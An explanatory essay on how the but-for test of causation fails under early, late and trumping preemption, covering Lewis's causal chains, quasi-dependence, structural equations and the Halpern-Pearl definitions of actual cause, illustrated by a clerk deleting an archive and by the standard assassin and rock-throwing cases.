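# Early, late and trumping preemption: three ways the but-for test for causing harm fails

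## The but-for test and harms that have a backup cause

The but-for test counts an act as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without the act. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, Ben runs a red light and hits Alice's car. Had Ben stopped, Alice would have driven through the junction unharmed, so running the light passes the test. Lawyers also call it the *sine qua non* test or the necessary-condition test, and some philosophers have based theories of causation on the same idea.

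The but-for test gives the wrong result when a harm has a backup cause, meaning an event or process that did not cause the harm but would have done so if the actual cause had been absent. The harm would have happened anyway, so the actual cause fails the test. Philosophers call this preemption. It can be early, late or "trumping", depending on when the backup stops, or whether it stops at all.

### Why people use the test

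In Anglo-American law, an act must meet two requirements to count as the cause of an injury. "Cause in fact" concerns what actually happened, while "proximate cause" excludes harms that are too remote, freakish or coincidental to hold the defendant responsible for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (Moore 2024), the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit definition of cause in fact in both torts and criminal law. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a statute that raises a drug offender's sentence when death "results from" use of the drug. The Court held that the ordinary meaning of this phrase requires proof that the death would not have happened without that use.

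The but-for test has moral appeal. People blame someone who causes a bad result more than someone who merely tries to, and if that extra blame has a basis, it would seem to matter whether the result was coming anyway. The philosopher David Lewis started his theory of causation from the same thought. He wrote in *Causation* (1973) that "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," and the difference has to be from what would have happened without it.

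Some critics object that the but-for test counts too many things as causes. Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, but hardly anyone would list it among the causes. Lawyers can exclude many such factors using the doctrine of proximate cause. Other critics point to preemption, where the test leaves out something that plainly was a cause. Proximate cause cannot fix this, because it only removes candidates.

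### Counterfactual dependence

A clerk enters a command that deletes a client's only archive, and the client loses 100 units of value. This loss has no backup cause, because nobody and nothing else was going to delete the archive. The loss *counterfactually depends* on the command, meaning that it would not have occurred if the clerk had not entered the command.

Lewis made this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C resembles the actual world more closely than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true if A is impossible.) Event E depends on event D when two such conditionals are true: if D occurred, E would occur, and if D did not occur, E would not occur. If both events actually occurred, the first conditional is automatically true, so only the second,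 which is the but-for test, needs checking.

The two events must also be *distinct*: neither may be identical to the other, be part of it, or imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of writing a name. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry". In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul describe Suzy slamming a door. She could not have slammed it without shutting it, but shutting it did not cause her to slam it. Likewise, deleting the archive's first folder is part of deleting the archive, not a cause of it, even though the whole archive would not have been deleted if that folder had not been.

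When we suppose the act away, the standard approach is to keep everything before it the same. People sometimes reason differently. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, imagines someone saying that if he had jumped out of the window just now, there would have to have been a safety net, because he isn't crazy. This is called *backtracking*, because he supposes a change in the present and then revises the past to make sense of it. On the standard reading, there is still no net, and the man falls.

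Without a ban on backtracking, effects would count as causes of their own causes. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure. A backtracker may infer that if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been higher too, which makes the pressure depend on the reading. Lewis replies that the barometer would have been malfunctioning, because breaking one delicate instrument is a smaller departure from what actually happened than changing the weather.

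The ban matters for harm as well. Suppose a scheduled job was going to delete the archive at midnight if the clerk had not already deleted it. With the past held fixed, the job is still on the schedule if she holds back, so the archive is lost either way and her command fails the but-for test. Without the ban, somebody might argue that her command passes, by assuming a cancellation that nobody made. On this argument, the clerk is careful, so she would have held back only if the client still needed the archive, and in that case a colleague would have cancelled the job and the archive would have survived.

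Lewis defended the ban by appeal to similarity. The later a supposed world departs from ours, the longer the two match perfectly, and under deterministic laws any departure, early or late, needs some small violation of law. So there is normally no reason to depart until just before the event in question. He later tried to explain the resulting asymmetry between past and future by the claim that it takes only a small "miracle" to leave the actual course of events and a large one to rejoin it. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that this is false for a world with thermodynamics like ours, and the objection is a serious one for anybody who wants to explain the direction of time this way. It does little damage to the but-for test, which needs only some workable way of holding the past fixed. Collins and his co-authors supply one by stipulation:

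1. Take the complete state of the world at the time of the act.
2. Change it locally, and just enough that the act does not occur.
3. Run the changed state forward under the actual laws.
4. See whether the harm occurs. If it does, it did not depend on the act.

The price is a rule that causes come before their effects, which makes trouble for stories about time travel and none for clerks.

### How to read a structural equation

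Much of the recent work on preemption uses *structural equations*, which state how the value of each variable in a causal model is fixed by the values of others. Let C be 1 if the clerk enters the command and 0 if she does not, and let L be the client's loss in units. For the case without a backup one equation is enough:

L = 100 × C

The equals sign in a structural equation is misleading. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) compares it to an assignment statement in a programming language, which computes the right-hand side and gives that value to the variable on the left. We therefore cannot rearrange the equation into C = L/100, as we could in ordinary algebra. If a disk failure destroys the archive, L is 100, but it does not follow that the clerk typed anything.

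To work out what would have happened, we *intervene* on a variable. To intervene on C, we replace whatever normally settles its value (the clerk's reasons, say, which lie outside the model) with C = 0, leave every other equation alone, and solve again. L falls from 100 to 0, so the loss depends on the command. If we instead intervene on L, supposing that a technician locks the disk in time, we replace the equation for L with L = 0, and C keeps its value of 1. Changes pass from the right side of an equation to the left and never back, so the ban on backtracking is built into the notation.

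Halpern argues that defining causation with equations that are already causal isn't circular, because the equations only record what would follow from interventions, not what caused what on a particular occasion. People can agree about the first and still disagree about the second. The choice of variables is a more practical worry, because a verdict holds only relative to a model. The equation above has no variable for a scheduled job, so anyone who used it where such a job existed would conclude that the loss depended on the clerk, simply because the model omitted the backup cause.

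### The archive and the scheduled job

The clerk deletes the client's only archive, a loss of 100 units. If she had not, a scheduled job would have deleted it at midnight.

In the archive example, we stipulate that the job would certainly have worked and that the clerk would otherwise have left the system alone. Real cases are seldom so clear on either point. Moore discusses a case in which a defendant destroys a life preserver on a tug and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. To apply the but-for test, we would have to work out whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, and whether they would have thrown it far enough and in time. We would also have to decide whether to replace the defendant's act with a scenario in which the life preserver is intact or one in which heavy seas destroy it instead. These are real difficulties for the test, but they concern finding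 out or specifying what would have happened. The test fails in the archive example even though we know exactly what would have happened.

In the early version, the clerk enters a command at 17:00 that immediately removes the job from the schedule and deletes the archive at midnight. To apply the test, we suppose that the clerk never entered the command but that everything before 17:00 was the same. The job would then have stayed on the schedule and deleted the archive at midnight, so the client would have lost the same 100 units at the same moment.

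**Late version.** The clerk's command runs at 23:59. The job starts on time a minute later and finds nothing to delete. Take away the command and the archive lasts until midnight, when the job deletes it. The client is again down 100 units. (Some repairs of the test make a great deal of that extra minute.)

In the **trumping version**, the clerk's command and the job's command both reach the system at midnight. The system obeys the higher-ranking user, who is the clerk. Neither command blocks or outruns the other. Without the clerk's command, the system would carry out the job's, and the loss would still be 100 units at midnight.

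In each version the client lost 100 units and would have lost the same amount without the clerk, so on the but-for test she did not cause the loss. Collins distinguishes the patterns by when the process from the backup cause is cut off. In early preemption this happens before the effect occurs, in late preemption only when the effect occurs, and in trumping it never happens. The timing makes no difference to the simple test, whose result depends only on whether the loss would still occur without the command. It matters when people try to repair the test, because a repair that works for one pattern can fail for another.

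Under the but-for test, the job did not cause the loss either, because without it the clerk's command would still have deleted the archive. That is the right answer about the job, but the test then implies that neither the clerk nor the job caused the loss of 100 units, even though the archive would have survived if both had been absent.

### Preemption and symmetric overdetermination

Preemption is easy to confuse with *symmetric overdetermination*, because the but-for test gives the same result for both. In symmetric overdetermination, two processes bring about the effect together, each is sufficient for it, and neither has a better claim to be its cause. Suppose two clerks of equal rank each order the deletion, and at midnight the system carries out both orders at once. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest.

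If each of two events would have been enough for the harm without the other, then removing either one still leaves the other to produce it, so the harm does not depend on either one alone. This is true regardless of which process produced the harm, when it did so, or whether one of them stopped. The but-for test therefore gives the same result for the two equal clerks and for the clerk with her scheduled job. In each case, it counts neither event as a cause.

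On reflection, we do judge these cases differently. Moore describes two fires that merge and burn down a house, and then a fire that burns the house down shortly before a second fire arrives. Where the fires merge, courts hold each culpable fire-starter liable. Where one fire comes first, they hold only the person who started that fire liable. So judges who officially apply the but-for test depart from it in both situations, and in different ways. The UK Supreme Court has openly departed from it in insurance law. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's Application of Causation Principles Has Wide Implications* (2021) reports that the court accepted in a 2021 ruling that where a loss has several concurrent causes, an event can be a proximate cause without passing the but-for test.

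Lewis was much less sure than the courts about the symmetric cases, and he set them aside as useless for testing a theory because he had no firm untutored opinion about them. A defender of the but-for test could likewise say that "neither caused it" is no worse than the alternatives when nothing distinguishes the two candidates. That defence is not available for preemption, because in the early and late versions of the archive example the clerk, not the job, is obviously the cause. This makes preemption the more damaging counterexample, so theories meant to rescue the test concentrate on it.

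A no-harm rule forbids an agent to cause harm. The law against killing is one example, since to kill someone is to cause their death. Such a rule needs a test for what counts as causing. If it uses the but-for test, the clerk can destroy the archive in any of the three versions without breaking the rule, because a job would have destroyed it anyway.

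## Early preemption: the backup is cut off before the harm

In the early version of the archive example, the clerk's command cancels the scheduled job at 17:00, and nothing else threatens the archive for the next seven hours. The but-for test takes no account of those hours, but its best-known repair, which Lewis proposed in 1973, relies on what is true during them.

Lewis later distinguished early from late preemption in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986). In early preemption, the actual cause stops the backup well before producing the harm itself. The backup may never start, as in Collins's example, where Billy stands by with a rock in case Suzy does not throw hers at a bottle. It may also be stopped after it has started. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther describe Suzy's rock knocking Billy's off course in mid-flight and then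 breaking a window. Both cases count as early because, at some time before the breakage, Billy can no longer cause it.

### Two assassins

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two shooters agree that one of them will kill a dictator at a public appearance. Both take aim. One pulls her trigger, and her partner, seeing this, holds his fire. Her bullet kills the dictator. If she had not fired, her partner would have, so her shot fails the but-for test.

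Structural equations show where this result comes from. Each variable is 1 if the statement beside it is true and 0 if it is false:

- X: she pulls the trigger.
- Y: her partner is ready to fire.
- P: her bullet is on its way to the dictator.
- B: her partner's bullet is on its way to the dictator.
- H: the dictator dies.

The equations are:

P = X

B = Y and not X

H = P or B

The equation for B represents the preemption, since the partner fires only if he is ready and she does not shoot. We can work out each case from left to right.

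| Case | X | Y | P | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She does not shoot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Her partner is not ready | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test her shot, we change X from 1 to 0. This changes P from 1 to 0, which by itself would save the dictator. But it also changes B from 0 to 1, which kills him, so H stays at 1 and her shot fails the test. Her partner's readiness also fails, as the scheduled job did.

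The archive example has the same equations. X is the clerk's command, Y is the job's place on the schedule before 17:00, and the client's loss is 100 × H.

### Lewis's chain of dependence

Lewis agreed that an event causes whatever depends on it, but he denied that an effect must depend on each of its causes. In his 1973 theory, a *causal chain* is a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first depends on the one just before it. One event causes another if and only if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. A single dependence is a chain with one link, so every act that passes the but-for test still counts as a cause. The definition also covers acts that are connected to the harm by a longer chain, even if the harm would have happened without them.

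For the assassins, the Stanford Encyclopedia uses the bullet in mid-flight as the event in the middle:

1. If she had not pulled the trigger, her bullet would not have been in the air.
2. If her bullet had not been in the air, the dictator would have lived, because her partner had already given up his shot.

In the model, step 2 means setting P to 0 while X keeps its actual value of 1. B is still 0, because the backup fires only if she does not pull the trigger, so H is "0 or 0", which is 0. Some events depend on her partner's having taken aim, such as his lowering the rifle afterwards, but the death does not depend on any of them. Lewis's definition therefore counts her shot, but not her partner's readiness, as a cause of the death.

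The death depends on the bullet, and the bullet on the trigger pull, but the death does not depend on the trigger pull. This is possible because, as Collins points out, counterfactuals are not transitive. "If A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not together imply "if A, then C", because each conditional concerns the closest worlds in which its own "if" clause is true. In the closest worlds without the bullet, she pulled the trigger and something went wrong with the shot. In the closest worlds without the trigger pull, her partner is still waiting to see what she does.

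This assumes that her partner has given up for good. If he would have fired on seeing the dictator still standing, the death would not have depended on her bullet, and Lewis's chain would break at step 2. The example would then be a case of late preemption.

### Finding the middle event

In the archive example, the middle event can be the command waiting in the system at 20:00. It would not have been there if the clerk had not entered it at 17:00. If it had vanished at 20:00, the archive would have survived, because the job had been off the schedule for three hours and nothing else was going to delete the files at midnight. So a chain connects the clerk to the loss, and on Lewis's account she caused it.

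The choice of 20:00 is arbitrary, but not every event will do. Her entering the command comes too early, because without it the job stays on the schedule. The wiping of the disk at midnight comes too late, at least if we count it as the same event whichever program does it, because it would have happened without her. Lewis's repair needs an event between these limits, and *Postscripts to "Causation"* argues that early preemption generally supplies one. (With several backups, the chain may need more links.)

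The backup can still be in place at the time of the middle event, as long as it is already certain to be cut off before it does the harm. Suppose the clerk's command sends the scheduler a cancellation notice at 17:00, and the notice takes until 21:00 to arrive. At 20:00 the job is still on the schedule. But if the command vanished then, the notice would still cancel the job at 21:00, and the archive would survive.

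Lewis knew of two strange situations in which no middle event exists. In one, a cause acts across a gap in time, as if the clerk's command left no trace in the system after 17:00 and the files disappeared at midnight. In the other, there are infinitely many backups. One is cut off 128 seconds before the harm, another 64, another 32, and so on, so at every moment before the harm some backup is still a threat. In both situations we would still call the actual cause a cause, but the chain analysis would not. This didn't worry Lewis, because he thought we formed our judgments about such cases in a world that does not work like that. That seems reasonable for a test of harm.

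The chain analysis also applies where chance is involved, and there Lewis says that one event depends on another if it would have been much less likely without the other. He imagines a reliable system that is already running and will very probably produce some effect. Somebody throws a switch that turns it off and turns on an unreliable system, which works by luck. Throwing the switch made the effect less likely but still caused it, because the unreliable system would probably not have worked without the switch, and the effect depended on that system working. If the effect is a harm, then a person can cause a harm by an act that made it less likely.

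### Why the repair needs the ban on backtracking

Lewis anticipated an objection to step 2. If her bullet had not been in the air, that would surely have been because she had not pulled the trigger. In that case her partner would have fired, and the dictator would have died anyway. So the death does not depend on the bullet, and there is no chain.

The objector is backtracking, which here means starting with P = 0, inferring X = 0 from the equation P = X, and then working forward to B = 1 and H = 1. Lewis replies that she would still have pulled the trigger and that the shot would somehow have failed. In the archive example, a backtracker would argue that if no command had been waiting at 20:00, the clerk must not have entered one, so the job would have run at midnight. If we allow that argument, the clerk is no longer a cause of the loss, which is the same verdict the simple but-for test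 gives.

In the barometer example, the ban on backtracking kept out false causes. Collins and colleagues note that Lewis's analysis also needs the ban to identify true causes in cases of early preemption.

We have to imagine that a command the clerk entered correctly is gone three hours later for no reason, which is a little odd. But every intervention on a variable involves something like this, and anyone who accepts interventions for the simple but-for test has no obvious grounds to reject them here.

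### The price: causation becomes transitive

On Lewis's definition, causation is *transitive*, which means that if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. In 1973 Lewis simply asserted that causation must be transitive. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he connected transitivity with the way we establish causal claims by tracing chains. Collins and colleagues develop a similar argument. We often defend the claim that C caused E by saying that C caused D, which caused E. If transitivity sometimes failed, we would have to check every link to see whether it allowed the inference, and we seldom know enough to do that.

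That is a good reason to expect the first event in a causal chain to be a cause of the last most of the time, but a weaker reason to think it always is, since we rely on many inferences that have exceptions.

The best-known apparent exception comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose above a hiker and rolls towards her. She sees it and ducks, the boulder misses, and she walks on unhurt. Lewis's analysis gives us a chain:

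1. If the boulder had not broken loose, she would not have ducked.
2. If she had not ducked, she would have been hurt, because the boulder was already on its way.

This reasoning implies that the boulder's breaking loose caused her to escape unhurt, which almost nobody would say. The boulder endangered her, and she would have been fine without it. The simple but-for test gives the right answer here, although it gave the wrong one in the case of the assassins.

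It would be convenient if the hiker's case had a different structure from the assassins', so that a small change to the definition could exclude it. But write F for the boulder's breaking loose, D for the duck and S for the hiker's staying safe. Then:

D = F

S = D or not F

Now take the assassins, with the partner ready to fire, so that Y is 1. B becomes "not X", and the equations reduce to:

P = X

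H = P or not X

The two cases have the same equations with different letters. The trigger pull both sends a bullet and calls off the partner, just as the boulder both endangers the hiker and makes her duck. Any test that uses only these equations must treat the cases alike, so if it counts the trigger pull as a cause of the death, it must also count the boulder as a cause of the hiker's safety.

To tell the hiker's case from the dictator's, we need further information, such as what normally happens. Hikers normally stay unhurt, and dictators do not normally die at public appearances. Andreas and Günther report that the definitions of causation by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handle the boulder correctly once they include a condition about normality, but still don't handle every case with the same facts correctly.

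Lewis accepted that the boulder was a cause of her safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued in 2004 that we resist this conclusion because we confuse what rolling boulders generally do with what this one did. Boulders rolling at people tend to hurt them, so it sounds wrong to say that one kept somebody safe. But Lewis says a causal claim concerns one particular occasion, and on this occasion the boulder made her duck, which kept her safe.

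This explains some of the resistance, but it works less well for an example that Collins and colleagues discuss. A train is heading for a fork whose two tracks later rejoin, and a woman lies tied to the rails just beyond that point. Jill flips the switch, so the train takes the left track instead of the right, and it kills the woman. The train was on the left track because of Jill, and once it was there the death depended on its being there, since it had passed the fork and could no longer take the right track. On Lewis's analysis, Jill therefore caused the death. Flipping a switch has no general tendency to save people tied up beyond the point where the tracks rejoin, so we can't be resisting this conclusion because we confuse a general tendency with a particular case. We resist it simply because we think the train's route made no difference.

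Suppose the clerk enters no command of her own and only moves the scheduled job to another server, where it deletes the archive at midnight as it would have done anyway. The job's presence on the new server at 20:00 depends on what she did, and the loss depends on the job's presence there. By Lewis's chain analysis, she is therefore a cause of the loss, just as she was when she cancelled the job and deleted the archive herself. A no-harm rule that used this analysis would forbid both acts. But the analysis ignores an obvious difference between them. Her own command would have destroyed the archive even if there had never been a job, while moving the job would have done nothing without a job to move.

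### Can a defender of transitivity escape?

Some alleged exceptions to transitivity are easier to deal with. In Douglas Ehring's example, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, and the flame turns purple and ignites some nearby material. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul replies that the salts caused one aspect of the flame, its colour, while a different aspect, its touching the material, caused the ignition. Cei Maslen makes a similar point with contrasts. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the presence of a flame rather than none caused the ignition. On either account, the effect in the first claim is not the cause in the second, so transitivity does not apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the boulder case cannot be handled in the same way.

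Another possible reply is to reject the second link in the hiker's chain. Her ducking kept her safe only by preventing a collision that would have prevented her from walking on. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, and some doubt that it is causation at all. Without that link, the boulder is no longer a cause of her safety. The verdict on the assassins doesn't change, because their chain runs through a bullet that travels from the gun to the victim. But Lewis can't exclude double prevention without adding something to counterfactual dependence, since the hiker's safety does depend on her ducking. Excluding it also wouldn't help with Jill's case, because the train travels all the way from the switch to the woman on the rails.

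Andreas and Günther, whose chapter draws on their 2025 paper *Factual Difference-Making*, agree that the chain solves early preemption if we ban backtracking. They object that Lewis has abandoned his original idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. The trigger pull makes no difference to whether the dictator dies, but it counts as a cause on his definition because it starts a chain in which each link makes a difference to the next. They conclude that transitivity "backfires" in the boulder case, and they question whether Lewis had any reason to impose it other than to solve early preemption. They are promoting a rival theory, but this criticism does not rely on it, and they note that many counterfactual theories no longer impose transitivity.

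Transitivity has some support apart from its use in handling preemption, since people trace causes through chains in history and in ordinary life without thinking about preemption. But tracing the chain gives the wrong verdict on the clerk who only moves the job, even though it gives the right one on the clerk who deletes the archive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, if a theory could handle preemption in some other way, its defenders could give up transitivity and accept the counterexamples. Lewis needed another way in any case, because there is no chain to find when the backup is still running at the moment of the harm.

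## Late preemption: the backup is halted only by the harm itself

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, but his rock flies through the space where the bottle stood a moment before. Hall, who also devised the boulder case, introduced this example, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still treats it as the standard illustration of preemption. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though she, not Billy, obviously broke it.

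In late preemption, the backup fails only because the harm has already occurred. The assassin's partner held his fire, but Billy's rock travels the whole distance and would have broken the bottle if it had still been there. The archive example is also late preemption when the clerk's command runs at 23:59 and the job at midnight.

### One changed equation

The letters from the assassins' case can be reused, with new meanings:

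- X: Suzy throws.
- Y: Billy throws.
- P: Suzy's rock hits the bottle.
- B: Billy's rock hits the intact bottle.
- H: the bottle shatters.

The equations are:

P = X

B = Y and not P

H = P or B

The middle equation for the assassins was "B = Y and not X". If we draw an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, the two cases differ only in where the arrow that blocks the backup begins. It begins at the act, X, in early preemption and at P, the last stage of the process that the act sets off, in late preemption.

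| Case | X | Y | P | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy throws but her rock misses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why Lewis's chain of dependence fails here. Removing Suzy's rock in mid-air does not save the bottle, because Billy's rock is still coming, whereas removing the assassin's bullet in mid-air did save the dictator. The last link in such a chain must be an event that the shattering depends on, and this model has none, because changing any of the other four variables on its own leaves H at 1.

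Dividing Suzy's throw into finer stages doesn't help. In the archive example, the middle event would have to come after the job could no longer delete the files but before the files were gone. There is no such time, because the job can delete the files until they are gone.

### Treating a later harm as a different harm

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and the pieces would have flown in a slightly different direction. So perhaps it would have been a different shattering. Philosophers call an event *fragile* if it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. If the shattering is fragile, it depends on Suzy's throw after all, but not on Billy's, which made no difference to when or how the bottle broke.

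This repair also gives the right results for the archive. Without the clerk's command, the job would have deleted the archive at midnight, but the deletion at 23:59 would not have occurred. If we date the client's loss to the minute, it therefore depends on the clerk and not on the job.

Lewis rejected the repair because it creates too many causes. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man eats dinner and then drinks a poison that kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach. Without the dinner he would have died sooner and in less pain. On this view that would have been a different death, so the dinner is a cause of his actual death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the same point with a forest fire that December rain delays from January to February. Hardly anyone would say that the rain caused the fire.

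This error would be serious in a rule about harm. Suppose a technician notices the clerk's command and tries to cancel it, but only delays the deletion from 23:58 to 23:59. The deletion at 23:59 would not have occurred without her attempt. If we treat it as a different loss from a deletion at 23:58, she caused the loss she was trying to prevent.

If we amended the repair so that only acts that bring a harm forward count as its causes, it would rule out the technician, the dinner and the rain, but also some actual causes. For example, suppose the job would have run at 23:58, but entering the clerk's command slows the system and delays the job until midnight. Her command then deletes the archive at 23:59. She is still the cause, even though the archive would have disappeared a minute sooner without her. Lewis's chain would give the right result here, because once the job is delayed, the waiting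 command does bring the deletion forward. But the chain makes causation transitive again, which brings back the false positives.

The repair also has trouble accounting for the size of the harm. The client lost 100 units, but without the clerk's command they would have kept the archive for only one more minute. That minute isn't worth 100 units, even if the two deletions count as different losses.

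### Quasi-dependence

In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed another solution, which he called *quasi-dependence*. It starts from the thought that whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle should depend on what happened between her hand and the bottle, and not on who else was throwing rocks nearby. The test has three steps:

1. Take the process that runs from Suzy's throw to the shattering.
2. Imagine a process with exactly the same intrinsic character, under the same laws, but with Billy and his rock absent.
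3. Ask whether the shattering depends on the throw in the imagined case.

The shattering depends on Suzy's throw when she throws alone, so in the original case it quasi-depends on her throw. Lewis then allowed each link in a causal chain to be either dependence or quasi-dependence. Billy's throw fails the test because his rock never hits the bottle. To apply the test to the archive, we imagine a second server where the same command runs at 23:59 and nobody has scheduled a job. The loss there depends on the command, so the clerk caused the original loss.

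Quasi-dependence can link Suzy's throw to the shattering in one step, so it does not need transitivity. It also counts both events in a tie as causes. If two clerks of equal rank each order the deletion, each order is just like one that deletes an archive on its own. Courts treat merged fires the same way.

But quasi-dependence seems to give the wrong result for Jill, who sent the train down the left track when either track would have taken it to the woman on the rails. Suppose the train makes the same journey along the left track, but the right track is missing. If Jill had not flipped the switch, the train would have left the rails and the woman would have lived, so the woman's death quasi-depends on the flip. The clerk who only moves the scheduled job to another server also counts as a cause of the loss, since we can imagine the same move with the old server out of service. To avoid these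 results, a defender of quasi-dependence would have to explain why the right track is part of the process that Jill started while Billy's rock is not part of Suzy's.

Lewis himself became dissatisfied with quasi-dependence, partly because he thought it failed in cases of trumping.

### Holding fixed the backup's failure

People usually explain why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't by pointing out that Billy's rock never hit it. In a third repair of the test, we suppose that Suzy did not throw, but *hold fixed* the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. In the model, we set X to 0 and keep B at its actual value of 0. P becomes 0, so H is "0 or 0", which is 0. The shattering therefore depends on Suzy's throw, given that Billy's rock does not hit.

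The same method works for the assassins if we hold fixed that the partner's bullet was never on its way. It therefore handles both early and late preemption without assuming that causation is transitive. The difficulty is saying which facts we may hold fixed.

**Yablo's de facto dependence.** Stephen Yablo proposed in 2002 that an effect depends "de facto" on its cause, meaning that the effect depends on the cause once we hold the right facts fixed. As Andreas and Günther explain, this definition would be useless if we could hold any fact fixed. Suppose the clerk sneezed at 23:00. Then it is true that she sneezed or the archive survived. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the sneeze, the archive must survive, so the sneeze would count as a cause of the loss.

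Yablo excludes such facts in two steps. First, he rejects a fact if, with it held fixed, the effect still needs everything it would have needed without the supposed cause. Without Suzy's throw, the shattering would have needed Billy's. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the shattering no longer needs Billy's throw, so this fact is acceptable. Second, Yablo requires the acceptable fact to be more natural than any unacceptable alternative, but he deliberately leaves "natural" undefined.

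Holding the wrong fact fixed can lead to mistakes. Andreas and Günther, drawing on L. A. Paul and Hall, consider the fact that Suzy's rock was never far ahead of Billy's. If we hold this fixed and suppose that Billy never threw, Suzy's rock has to stay close to the one in Billy's hand, so the bottle survives and Billy's throw seems to count as a cause. The fact held fixed is a little contrived, but not obviously unnatural.

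**Hitchcock's active routes.** In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock avoided the appeal to naturalness by using the model's structure. A *route* is a sequence of variables in which each appears on the right-hand side of the next one's equation. To test a route from a possible cause to an effect, we hold fixed any variables that lie only on other routes between the two. The route is active if the effect then depends on the possible cause.

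Suzy's throw leads to the shattering by two routes, X → P → H and X → P → B → H. To test the shorter route, we hold B at 0 and set X to 0. This makes H 0, so the route is active and her throw is a cause. Billy's throw has only one route, Y → B → H, so there is nothing to hold fixed. Setting Y to 0 leaves H at 1, so his throw is not a cause.

**Halpern's modified definition.** Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, removes the restriction to routes and lets us hold any variables in the model at their actual values. Let A be the variable for a possible cause (or several variables together), with actual value a, and let E be the effect. Then A = a is an actual cause of E, in a given model and background conditions, if it meets three conditions:

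- AC1: A = a and E both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, and another value a′ for A, such that E would not occur if we set A to a′ and held every variable in W at its actual value.
- AC3: No smaller part of A = a meets the first two conditions by itself.

In symbols, AC2 requires that [A ← a′, W ← w] not-E is true, where w stands for the actual values of W and the arrows for interventions. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single event that passes it still counts as a cause.

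Suzy's throw meets AC1 because she threw and the bottle shattered. It meets AC2 when we hold B fixed, and AC3 because a single event has no smaller part to consider. Billy's throw fails AC2 because Suzy's throw still shatters the bottle when we set Y to 0, whichever facts we hold fixed.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. If Suzy threw and sneezed, taking away both would save the bottle once we hold B at 0, but taking away the throw alone is enough, so the sneeze is not part of the cause. For the same reason, the two throws together are not a cause. In a tie, with the equation "H = X or Y", neither throw meets AC2 alone, but the two together do. Halpern calls each throw *part of* a cause and says this is often what we mean by a "cause" in ordinary speech.

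### Why Halpern allows only actual facts

Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed us to imagine changes to other variables. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we could suppose that Billy had not thrown, in which case the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. The danger is that we could show Billy's throw to be a cause in the same way, by supposing that Suzy had not thrown.

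To prevent this, the earlier definitions add a second test. If we make the imagined change but keep the possible cause, the effect must still occur even when we reset other variables to their actual values. Suppose that Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we reset B to its actual value of 0. The bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails the test.

The 2001 version still gives the wrong result in an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it. A third man loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. If we imagine that the second man fired and the third did not, the prisoner's death depends on the first man's loading the gun, so the 2001 version counts loading an unfired gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 version avoids this result by requiring the effect to occur even if we make only some of the imagined changes. The 2015 version does not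 need this condition, because it rules out imagining that the second man fired.

Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition, including his own, is correct, and that the most we can do is show that a definition is useful.

Holding only actual facts fixed does not solve every problem. Take the clerk who only moves the job. Let X mean that she moves it, N that it is on the new server at midnight, O that it is on the old one, and H that the archive is lost. Then N = X, O = not X, and H = N or O. If we hold O at its actual value, 0, and suppose that she did not move the job, it is on neither server and the archive survives, so she caused the loss under the modified definition. Halpern finds that flipping a switch likewise causes a train's arrival if the model has a separate variable for each track, but not if a single variable records which track the train takes.

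The usual response, as with the boulder, is to consider what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than structural equations. In a later version of this approach, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, consider only imagined situations at least as normal as what actually happened. Andreas and Günther report that Halpern also treats situations that obey the equations as more normal than those that break them. The clerk who moved the job therefore doesn't count as a cause of the harm, because a situation with the job on neither server breaks an equation.

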